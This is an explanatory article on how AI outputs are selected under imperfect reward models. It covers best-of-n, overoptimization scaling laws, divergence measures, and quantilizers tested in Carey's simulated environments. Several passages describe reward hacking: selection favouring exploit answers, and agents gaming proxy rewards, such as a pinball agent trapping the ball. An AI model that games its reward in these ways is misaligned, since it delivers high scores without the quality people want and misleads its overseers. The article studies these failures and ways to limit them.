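# Soft, hedged and quantile-based selection of AI outputs

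## Why taking the highest-scoring answer can backfire

Selecting AI outputs means drawing several candidate answers from a model, scoring them, and using the scores to decide which one to return. It matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because they have no single answer to a prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and each run draws one at random according to those probabilities. These probabilities, before any selection, form the model's reference distribution for that prompt. Two runs on the same question may produce a sound proof and a flawed one. A good answer may come up only one time in ten, so developers often draw many and keep one.

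Choosing which answer to keep requires a judge, and people are too slow and expensive to read every candidate. Developers usually use a reward model instead, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number called the proxy score. They typically train it on comparisons. A person marks the better of two answers, and the network learns to give that answer the higher score. The proxy score only estimates the true reward, which is the quality people actually want, such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. Taking the highest-scoring answer can backfire because the two can differ.

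### Best-of-n

The simplest selection rule, best-of-n, draws n answers independently from the reference distribution, computes their proxy scores, and returns the highest-scoring answer. With n = 1, this is the same as using the model unaided. The method needs no retraining, works with almost any model, and can draw the n answers in parallel. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe it as one of the most widely used ways to improve answers when a model is in use, and note that developers of frontier models also rely on such methods during training.

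Each extra draw is another chance at a better answer, but when the proxy score is imperfect, it is also another chance at an answer that the reward model overrates. If the proxy score were the true reward, a larger n could only help, and the only real drawback would be the extra computing time, for gains that shrink as n grows.

### The winner's curse

Economists met this problem in auctions. When several bidders estimate what an item is worth, the highest estimate wins. That estimate is usually too high, so the winner overpays. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to best-of-n, where the candidates are the bidders and the proxy scores are the bids.

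The effect occurs even when the judge is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied it for business decisions in *The optimizer's curse*, and EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* page reproduces their smallest example. Three options are each worth zero, and an analyst estimates each value with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than its estimate. This happens because picking the highest estimate favours options with large positive errors.

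The overestimate grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. The expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution grows roughly as √(2 log n), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of best-of-n.

Disappointment is a weaker complaint than harm, however. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. Then the average true reward of an answer with proxy score s is

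E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and noise vary equally, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better than average. This real gain keeps growing as n grows. In this model, choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to overestimate its quality and may miss the best answer, but it still does better on average than choosing at random. For the true reward to fall, the errors must be of a worse kind than this model assumes.

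### The measurement of overoptimization

The derivation above comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. The researchers also measured whether the true reward does go down. Tracing the curve for large n would take an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and they defined its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then ran best-of-n with the proxies and checked the gold scores of the selected answers.

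The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. This is overoptimization. For best-of-n, a short formula fitted the gold score well:

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the answers from the reference distribution. The α term is the gain from selecting, and the β term is damage that grows with the square of d and so wins in the end. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards tested it with n up to 60,000.

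Larger proxy models had smaller β. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A stronger answering model did not help, since gold scores peaked at almost the same drift whether it had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning, which retrains the model to score well, also made gold scores rise and then fall, so the problem is not limited to best-of-n.

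Since independent normal noise cannot produce a fall, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the reward model scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the model may learn that longer is better without limit, and hard selection will then pick the answers for which that is false. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

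The team acknowledged a weakness in the design. The gold model is itself a reward model, with the same architecture as its proxies, and may make some of the same errors where people would not. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what labellers mark as better and what they really want. Both limitations probably make the measured problem look milder than it would with people as the standard.

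### What later work has confirmed

The rise and fall has reappeared with other models. Khalaf and colleagues used a public reward model as the gold model and proxies with 44 million parameters, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some of their runs the true reward peaked and then declined. In others the proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, and the best policy was not to select at all. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The best achievable gold reward grew in line with √(log M) as M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, rose from 600 to 300,000. More data therefore raises the peak, but too slowly to produce a reward model that is safe at any n.

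Tasks with checkable answers provide evidence that does not depend on a gold model. When Huang and colleagues ran best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first and then dropped as n increased. They also proved that such a drop can be severe. For any n, there are tasks on which the shortfall in true reward is at least of order √(n × ε²), up to logarithmic factors, where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary answers. A small average error on ordinary answers therefore does not rule out a large shortfall, because best-of-n selects answers with unusually high scores.

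It is less clear how common the problem is. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, examined 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, using pools of 32 answers per prompt. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than the average answer in only six pairings, all of which involved writing code. One reward model did best at n = 2 and had lost about 6 percentage points of correctness by n = 32. Three others reduced correctness as soon as n exceeded 1, and the worst of them reduced it by 17 points. With only 32 answers per prompt, the study reveals little about the top 1% of scores, and Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

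The highest-scoring answer can be less likely to be correct when it is chosen from a larger pool. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but wrong answers often had more widely spread scores. This combination is enough to make accuracy rise and then fall as the pool grows, because the top score in a small pool tends to belong to a correct answer, while the extreme scores that win in a large pool tend to come from the more spread-out wrong answers. In their data, best-of-n accuracy often improved slowly, levelled off or fell, while the chance that the pool contained at least one correct answer kept rising quickly.

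The distribution of the errors also matters in the simpler model where the score is the true reward plus independent noise. Gui and colleagues show that when the true reward is bounded and the errors are normal, best-of-n keeps improving as n grows. With the somewhat fatter tails of the Laplace distribution, it levels off. With heavy tails, which make huge errors more common, an extreme score eventually carries no information about quality, and best-of-n falls back to doing no better than a random draw. If the errors are largest for bad answers, best-of-n can end up worse than a random draw even when the errors are normal.

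### A worked example

The mechanism can be worked out exactly in a small artificial example. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so we can replace each answer's proxy score with its percentile u, the fraction of the reference distribution that scores lower. For a random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose the true reward equals u up to 0.98, and the top 2% of answers are exploits, which have very high proxy scores but a true reward of zero.

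The chance that all n draws fall below a given u is uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Writing Q(u) for the average true reward at percentile u, best-of-n has an average true reward of

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

This identity holds for any score without ties. It implies that best-of-n can get worse with n only if Q turns downward somewhere. In the example Q(u) = u up to 0.98 and zero above it, so the integral comes to

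V(n) = n/(n+1) × 0.98ⁿ⁺¹.

The first factor is what best-of-n would yield without exploits, and it rises towards 1 as n grows. The second falls towards zero because the pool is increasingly likely to contain at least one exploit.

| n | Winner's average proxy percentile | Chance that the winner is an exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 2.0% | 0.480 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 7.8% | 0.723 |
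| 16 | 0.941 | 27.6% | 0.668 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 72.6% | 0.265 |

Four draws are much better than one. Sixteen are slightly worse than four, and from n = 34 onward a single random answer would be better on average. The proxy score rises steadily throughout, so anyone watching only that column would miss the decline.

This reward model is excellent by ordinary standards. It ranks two random answers correctly about 96% of the time, because it goes wrong only when an exploit is involved. Developers commonly grade reward models by this kind of pairwise accuracy, but random pairs rarely include the top-scoring answers that selection favors. At n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of the distribution nearly half the time.

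The example is harsher than most measured cases. Real exploits are rarely worth exactly nothing, real scores are also noisy below the top, and the 0.98 boundary is arbitrary. But anyone can compute the example's true reward exactly, for best-of-n and for any rule that might replace it.

### Selecting less hard

One response to these problems is to build a better reward model. Another is to keep the flawed one and rely on it less. This is a form of mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal while deliberately limiting how hard one selects for it. The extreme version is no selection at all, which is safe in the example and yields 0.480. Best-of-4 yields about 50% more using the same flawed score, so a proxy can be useful even when selecting on it as hard as possible would do harm. The difficulty is getting most of that gain without knowing where the exploits begin.

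Researchers have proposed several kinds of rules for selecting answers without relying too heavily on the reward model's score. Top-quantile selection picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of answers, so no answer is certain to win merely by scoring highest. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring answers better odds. Hedging uses best-of-n or a related method, such as one that draws a random number of samples, and sets the selection strength at or below the estimated point where the true reward starts to fall. Minimum Bayes risk selection prefers the answer most similar to the other candidates, using similarity either in place of the reward model's score or as a bonus added to it. Pessimistic rules discount high scores on answers for which the reward model is likely to be wrong, such as those the reference distribution rarely produces.

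## How to measure the strength of selection

Selection rules can be compared by how much they raise or lower the probability of each answer. The number of samples is not enough to compare them, because soft selection from 64 answers can be gentler than best-of-4. If an answer has a probability of 0.1% under the reference distribution and a selection rule returns it 0.4% of the time, its density ratio is 4. The three standard measures of selection strength all summarize this ratio across answers. Unlike the similarity-based distances that some other rules use, they ignore how much the answers differ in content.

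### KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and the maximum ratio

Write w for the density ratio of an answer, E_ref for an average over the reference distribution, and E_sel for an average over the answers that the rule returns. Then, with natural logarithms,

KL divergence = E_sel[log w],

chi-squared divergence (χ²) = E_sel[w] − 1 = E_ref[(w − 1)²],

maximum density ratio = the largest value of w.

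Without selection, w is 1 for every answer, so both divergences are 0 and the maximum ratio is 1. The measures differ in how they treat answers that become much likelier. An answer that becomes a million times likelier enters the KL average with a value of about 14, the logarithm of a million, but it enters the chi-squared average with the full million. The maximum ratio depends only on the most inflated answer, however rarely the rule returns it. In general,

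KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) ≤ log(maximum ratio).

A cap on the maximum ratio therefore also limits the other two measures, but when the KL divergence is small, the maximum ratio and the third measure can still be very large.

For best-of-n, the winner's percentile u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 in the reference distribution, so w = n·uⁿ⁻¹, which reaches its maximum of n at u = 1. The average of log u for the winner is −1/n, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Integrating w² and subtracting 1 gives a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Mroueh (2024) derives these and several related formulas in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

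Top-quantile selection picks at random from the top 1/M of answers. This multiplies the probability of each answer in that fraction by M and reduces the probability of every other answer to zero. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence of log M from the original, a chi-squared divergence of M − 1, and a maximum probability ratio of M.

| Rule | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Maximum ratio |
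|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Random pick from the top quarter | 1.39 | 3 | 4 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 31 | 64 |
| Random pick from the top 1/64 | 4.16 | 63 | 64 |

Best-of-4 has lower divergences than a random pick from the top quarter because it makes only the very best answer four times as likely, while the random pick does this for every answer in that quarter.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula for best-of-n, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time, but this at most doubles that output's probability, so the true KL divergence stays below log 2 (about 0.69) while the formula grows without limit.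 The formula's error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. The formula is therefore accurate for long answers that the model almost never repeats word for word, but it can be far too high for multiple-choice questions.

### What a capped ratio guarantees

Suppose each answer has some cost c that is never negative, such as the damage done by a faulty program. Under any selection rule the average cost is E_ref[w·c]. If no density ratio exceeds M, then

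E_sel[c] ≤ M × E_ref[c].

If a model's unselected answers cause one dollar of damage on average, selection with a cap of 10 can raise that to at most ten dollars. The bound holds for any non-negative cost c and any errors in the reward model, including errors that systematically favour the most damaging answers. If c could be negative, benefits could offset harms in the average, and a selection rule could exceed the bound by dropping the beneficial answers and keeping the harmful ones.

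In the worked example with exploits in the top 2%, a cap of 4 limits the chance of returning one to 8%. Best-of-4 comes close to this limit, at 7.8%. For best-of-64 the limit is 128%, so it gives no protection.

The idea of limiting harm this way predates its use with language models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) presented Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, agents that act by top-quantile selection. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) applies the same bound to win rates. If the proxy score ranks 4% of random pairs of answers wrongly, the win rate it gives for a rule with a cap of 4 is off by at most 16 percentage points.

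### What chi-squared guarantees

The cap bounds the average error by M times its ordinary value. Chi-squared offers a bound that grows more slowly but starts from the mean squared error. Let e be the gap between an answer's proxy score and its true reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, gives

E_sel[|e|] = E_ref[w·|e|] ≤ √((1 + χ²) × E_ref[e²]).

Huang and colleagues use this inequality to prove that a rule with a chi-squared penalty can limit overoptimization. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² is roughly n/2 when n is large, so the bound grows with √n.

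Which bound is tighter depends on the errors and on the strength of selection. In the worked example, the reward model overrates 2% of answers by almost a full point. For best-of-4, the actual average error is 0.077, and the capped ratio bounds it at 0.08 while chi-squared bounds it at 0.21. For best-of-64, the actual error is 0.72, and chi-squared bounds it at 0.80 while the capped ratio gives a useless bound of 1.27.

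Chi-squared can also provide a floor for the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy score that has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the reference distribution. They rescale both so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there. The proxy p then equals r times the true reward t, plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that has standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with t. Selection can raise the average of this remainder by at most √χ², again by Cauchy–Schwarz. Rearranging gives

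E_sel[t] ≥ (E_sel[p] − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

A rule is therefore sure to improve on the unaided model if the proxy gain exceeds the penalty term. In the worked example, r is about 0.88. The floor on true reward is 0.65 for best-of-4, well above the unaided model's 0.48, but it falls to 0.57 for best-of-16 and 0.18 for best-of-64. The actual true rewards are 0.72, 0.67 and 0.26, so the floor follows the decline quite closely. Calculating the floor requires an estimate of r, and so some true rewards for ordinary answers, but none for the extreme answers that selection favours.

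### KL divergence and heavy tails

Developers use KL more than any other measure. When they retrain a model by reinforcement learning, they commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. Whether the penalty limits harm depends on how common very large errors are.

For any λ > 0, a standard inequality states that

λ × E_sel[e] ≤ KL + log E_ref[exp(λe)].

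If the errors average zero and have tails no fatter than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the last term is at most λ²σ²/2. Choosing the best λ then gives E_sel[e] ≤ √(2σ² × KL). For best-of-64, this bound is about 2.5σ. Mroueh shows that the same inequality caps the gain in proxy score, which explains why researchers so often find that the gain grows as the square root of the KL divergence.

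With heavy-tailed errors, exp(λe) has an infinite average for every λ > 0, so the inequality guarantees nothing. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the problem is with KL divergence itself, not the inequality. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−ax) for every a > 0. For any such distribution with a finite average, a change with arbitrarily small KL divergence can raise the average by any amount.

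The construction picks a high threshold t and a constant k. It raises the total probability of values above t to k/t, scaling their probabilities up by the same factor, and scales the other probabilities down slightly to compensate. This moves a probability of about k/t from ordinary values to values above t, so the average rises by at least about k. The KL divergence is at most about (k/t) × log(1/P(t)), where P(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t. The KL divergence therefore falls toward zero as t rises, while the average still increases by at least about k.

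Suppose that an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. An error above 1,000 then has a chance of one in a billion. Raising that chance to one in a hundred adds about 15 to the average error, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. The chi-squared divergences for the two changes are about 100,000 and 100 million, so a limit on chi-squared divergence would rule out both.

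If the true reward has thin tails, such a small KL divergence leaves its average almost unchanged, so the proxy score can be enormous while the answers are almost no better than the unaided model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although optimization only fails to improve the answers and doesn't make them worse. But if the damage that answers can do is also heavy-tailed, the same construction shows that the expected loss can be huge even when the KL divergence is tiny.

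Capping the density ratio would limit that loss, but it would not make a heavy-tailed score informative. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of the true reward and have much heavier tails than it does, top-quantile selection fails as best-of-n does, with the average true reward returning to its starting level as the score threshold rises. If the errors are independent and thin-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward rises without bound.

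### How far this failure applies to real reward models

Current reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. The team also searched for strings that Starling overrated. Returning the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Ordinary selection raises the score far more at the same KL. However, the search covered only a tiny part of all possible texts, and thin-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are thin-tailed too.

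Even when the errors have thin tails, the true reward is guaranteed to rise only if the errors are also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think a lack of independence explains why Gao's team saw the true reward fall.

Even when errors are bounded, KL divergence can stay small despite a large shift towards a rare mistake. Suppose one answer in a million is an exploit. A rule that returns exploits half the time has a KL divergence of about 6.2, the same as best-of-n with n near 1,350, but best-of-n would return an exploit at most 0.14% of the time. Chi-squared divergence distinguishes the two rules, at about 250,000 for the exploiting rule and roughly 680 for best-of-n.

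*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a related weakness keeps KL penalties from using human comparison data well. Its analysis relies on the coverage coefficient, which is the average density ratio E_sel[w] and equals 1 + χ². With a chi-squared penalty, the number of comparisons needed to compete with a given policy grows with that policy's coverage coefficient. With weaker penalties, the number can depend on the largest coefficient among all the policies that training might produce, including ones nobody would want.

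The practical advantage of chi-squared looks smaller than the theory might suggest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of penalty in five settings, including traffic control, insulin dosing and a chatbot. With the best variant and penalty strength for each measure, chi-squared achieved the higher median true reward in four settings, and KL did better in the fifth, a pandemic simulation. In the chatbot setting, the true reward was the score from a larger reward model. The starting model scored 16.4, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2. Training with the KL penalty gave 16.8 and with chi-squared 16.9, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. Chi-squared also tended to work over a wider range of penalty strengths, which matters to developers who cannot observe the true reward while tuning.

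### The best rule for each penalty

Each measure also leads to its own selection rule. Suppose a developer wants the highest average proxy score s, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference distribution. Many penalties have the form β × E_ref[f(w)], where β sets the strength and f is a convex function. The task is then to choose w for every answer so as to maximize

E_ref[s·w − β·f(w)], with w ≥ 0 and E_ref[w] = 1.

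The last condition keeps the probabilities summing to 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces it, so that each answer can be treated separately. At the optimum, any answer with w above zero satisfies s − λ = β·f′(w), so the rule's shape depends on how quickly f′ grows.

For the **KL penalty**, f(w) = w log w and f′(w) = log w + 1. Solving for w gives weights proportional to exp(s/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes the same form for a fixed KL limit. Each extra point of score multiplies an answer's weight by the same factor.

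For the **chi-squared penalty**, f(w) = (w − 1)² and f′(w) = 2(w − 1). The solution is w = max(0, (s − κ)/(2β)), where the cut-off κ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers that score below κ get no weight, and above κ the weight rises linearly with the score. Huang and colleagues define chi-squared with an extra factor of one half, which removes the 2 from the solution. They point out that the maximum ratio under this penalty grows at most in proportion to the range of scores divided by β, whereas under a KL penalty it can grow exponentially.

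A **density cap** allows ratios up to M without penalty and forbids higher ones. The optimal rule raises the best answer to w = M, then the next best, and so on until no probability is left. This happens after the top 1/M of the distribution, so the rule picks at random from that fraction without favoring the better answers in it. Sriraman and Block prove that penalizing the excess above M gives the same solution if the penalty per unit of excess probability equals the highest possible score.

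Soft best-of-n approximates the exponential weights, rejection sampling can approximate the linear ones, and top-quantile selection produces the flat ones. In the worked example, which shows how these shapes differ, the proxy score is the percentile itself, and each rule is tuned so that the answers it returns have an average percentile of 0.875, the same as best-of-7.

| Rule | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Maximum ratio | Chance of an exploit |
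|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | 1.08 | 2.99 | 7.98 | 14.8% |
| Linear weights above a cut-off | 1.17 | 2.56 | 5.33 | 10.4% |
| Flat pick from the top quarter | 1.39 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.0% |
| Best-of-7 | 1.09 | 2.77 | 7.00 | 13.2% |

Each of the three optimal rules has the lowest value on its own measure. Best-of-7 has only a slightly higher KL than exponential weights, but its maximum ratio is nearly twice that of the flat pick. The flat pick is the most aggressive rule in the table by KL but the gentlest by maximum ratio.

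The flat pick returns the fewest exploits here because the exploits are all at the very top, where the other rules put the most weight. If the same exploits were spread evenly through the top quarter, exponential weights would return one 6.9% of the time. The flat pick would still return one 8% of the time, because its chance doesn't depend on where in the top quarter the exploits are.

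## Choosing at random from the top fraction

Capping the density ratio leads to choosing uniformly at random from the top of the ranking. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this rule in 2015 as a design for agents that act in the world. The 2026 version for language models uses the same mathematics.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Taylor started from the usual model of an ideal agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an action's outcomes according to a numerical goal, and it corresponds to the proxy score for answers. As MIRI's announcement explains, this kind of agent can cause harm when its goal leaves out something people care about. Taylor's example is an agent that tries only to make money on the stock market, and so would crash the market if that made the most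 money.

A quantilizer also uses a base distribution over actions, written γ, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person would be to take it. For a language model, γ is the reference distribution. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps actions from the top down until their base probabilities add up to q, and draws one of them at random in proportion to γ.

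Let G(a) be the total base probability of all actions that rank above action a. The quantilizer then takes a with probability

P(a) = γ(a)/q, if G(a) + γ(a) ≤ q,

P(a) = 1 − G(a)/q, if a straddles the cut-off,

P(a) = 0, if G(a) ≥ q.

Here is an invented version of the trading example with q = 0.1. The plans run from the most to the least profitable.

| Plan | Base probability | Maximizer | 0.1-quantilizer |
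|---|---|---|---|
| Crash the market and profit from it | 0.1% | 100% | 1% |
| Bet heavily on a few shares | 3.9% | 0% | 39% |
| Pick a broad range of shares | 26% | 0% | 60% |
| Buy an index fund | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The quantilizer multiplies the probability of the two most profitable plans by ten. The third plan straddles the cut-off and gets the remaining probability. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution can produce.

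Taylor meant this to make precise the older idea of satisficing, which is accepting any option that is good enough. A known problem with satisficing is that building a maximizer to do the work is also good enough. A quantilizer could still build one, but with at most 1/q times the probability under the base distribution, so the risk is small if people would almost never do it. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of agents, the more general appeal of quantilization is that it makes it possible to call a class of actions safe without trusting any individual action in it.

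### The cost bound and its proof

Taylor's safety guarantee follows from the definition. In all three cases, P(a) is at most γ(a)/q, so a quantilizer obeys a density cap of M = 1/q. By the bound for capped rules, its expected harm, including any harm that the agent's goal leaves out, is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The expected harm reaches this bound when every harmful action ranks inside the top fraction q. The bound covers one decision at a time, and it is of little use unless actions drawn from the base distribution rarely do serious harm.

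Taylor also proved that no other rule gets more expected utility under the same restriction. A designer who knows nothing about the costs requires the expected cost to stay within 1/q times its base value for every possible cost function. One of these functions puts all the cost on a single action a, and for that function the requirement is met only if P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. The same holds for every other action, so the requirement is equivalent to a cap on the density ratio. Under this cap, a random pick from the top fraction gives the highest average utility, just as it gives the highest average proxy score.

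This optimality holds only if the designer knows nothing about the costs. A designer who knows that certain actions are harmless could do better by letting the agent take them more often than the cap permits.

### Choosing the fraction

The cost bound does not determine which q to use, but *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) offers a way to set it. Carey splits the true reward into an explicit part, which the designer has written down, and an implicit part, which is the rest. The agent also has human demonstrations of the task. The key assumption is that the demonstrators lose at most k on average through the implicit part. Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that teachers may forget to list some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

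If the implicit part can only lower the reward, then

average true reward ≥ average proxy score of the top fraction q − k/q.

A smaller q raises the first term but makes the second worse. In the worked example with exploits in the top 2%, the proxy score of a random answer exceeds its true reward by k = 0.0198 on average, and the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2. The floor is highest at q = √(2k), or about 0.2. The floor there is 0.80, which is also the average true reward because all the exploits rank in the top fifth. Best-of-n reaches at most 0.74 in this example, at n = 7.

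Moderate errors in choosing q do little harm here. The average true reward is still 0.75 with q at 0.1 or 0.4, though it falls to about 0.58 at 0.05 or 0.8. The best q varies with the square root of k, so a developer who can estimate the average error only to within a factor of four will still pick a q within a factor of two of the best one.

Carey also analyzed cases where the implicit part can raise the reward. If it can add at most c, quantilization still has the best guarantee, but the guaranteed minimum drops by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 9c for q = 0.1. If it can add any amount but subtract only a limited amount, either pure optimization or pure imitation has a better guarantee than quantilization. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee, because large unlisted benefits of the demonstrators' actions may have offset equally large harms.

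A common way to combine the two goals is to add a bonus for imitation to the proxy reward and take the action with the highest total. Another result shows that such an agent can choose an action that no demonstrator ever took. The demonstrations then contain no information about how harmful that action is, and the possible harm has no limit.

The cut-off can also be a score instead of a fraction. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent moves among states that each show a reward between 0 and 1, and in some corrupt states the reward shown is false. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those that show at least δ, and stays there. Let r be the largest possible share of corrupt states, and set δ to 1 − √r. If the share of all states that reach this cut-off is at least √r, corrupt states make up at most √r of the candidates, and the average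 true reward is at least (1 − √r)². For example, if at most 1% of states are corrupt, the cut-off is 0.9 and the guaranteed average is 0.81. If fewer states reach the cut-off, corrupt states can make up most of the candidates and the guarantee fails.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization in three simulated environments adapted from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of tasks for learning agents. In each, the agent received a proxy reward that differed from the true one.

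| Environment | True reward | Proxy reward | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car in a valley between two hills | Lose one point per time step until the finish | How far right the car is | 901 runs |
| Hopper, a simulated walking robot | Distance covered plus time spent hopping | Average forward lean at the ankle | 3,835 runs |
| Video Pinball, an Atari game | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Game score | 380 games |

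Carey played the Mountain Car runs by hand and shared the Hopper runs with a student volunteer. The pinball games came from an existing set of recordings of human players.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy them. Carey tested fractions from one half down to 1%, with five training runs for each, and compared these agents with a pure imitator, which copied all the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy reward.

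All three reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy reward. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish. The robot leaned forward and fell over. The pinball agent trapped the ball between the bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. These agents earned high proxy reward but low true reward, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than they did in every environment.

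The quantilizers compared much less favorably with the imitator. In Hopper, the agent that copied the top 1% clearly beat the imitator, but larger fractions brought no substantial gain. In the other two tasks, Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, which ignored the proxy reward and was the best agent in both. Carey's summary that quantilization outperforms the baselines overstates these results.

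The results also fit the theory poorly. Of the three environments, the guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because the penalty for trapping the ball can only lower the reward. Yet quantilization did best in Hopper, where the guarantee does not apply. Carey points out that the theorems describe an exact quantilizer, whereas a trained network only approximates one from limited demonstrations. This may matter a lot when q is small. The top 1% is 38 runs in Hopper but only about four games in Video Pinball, too few to teach a network to play. As q fell, the proxy reward rose in Mountain Car and Hopper but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball, which suggests that the pinball networks never properly carried out the selection.

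Hopper was also a favourable case, because leaning forward was correlated with better performance among the human players, so the runs with the most lean were mostly good. The experiments suggest that copying the best-scoring demonstrations avoids the worst exploits, but whether it improves on copying all of them depends on how well the proxy tracks the true reward among ordinary human runs.

### A version for language models

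As recently as 2024, the *Quantilization* page on the forum LessWrong described quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than something anyone could build. An exact quantilizer has to rank every possible action, which no agent can do. Sampling avoids this problem for language models, because a pool of drawn answers already reflects the reference distribution. Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post on the same forum, describe two sampling methods. One estimates the cut-off score from a sample, then keeps drawing until an answer exceeds it. The other draws N answers and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction.

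Sriraman and Block analysed the pooled version in March 2026. The rule draws N answers, ranks them by proxy score, and returns one chosen uniformly at random from the top ⌈N/M⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 100 and M = 5, it picks from the 20 highest-scoring answers. When N is no larger than M, only one answer qualifies and the rule is the same as best-of-n.

This rule respects the cap. If a set of answers has probability p under the reference distribution, a pool of N draws contains N × p answers from that set on average. The rule returns each answer in the pool with probability at most 1/⌈N/M⌉. It therefore returns an answer from the set with probability at most N × p/⌈N/M⌉, which is never more than M × p. So the pooled rule has the same cost bound as an exact quantilizer with q = 1/M, however small the pool.

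Sriraman and Block arrived at the rule by a different route from Taylor's. They looked for the selection rule that maximizes

E_sel[s] − R × E_ref[max(0, w − M)],

where s is the proxy score, w is the density ratio, and all scores lie between 0 and R. The second term charges for every bit of probability that an answer has beyond M times its original amount. Their Lemma 1 states that the solution is the reference distribution restricted to the top 1/M of scores.

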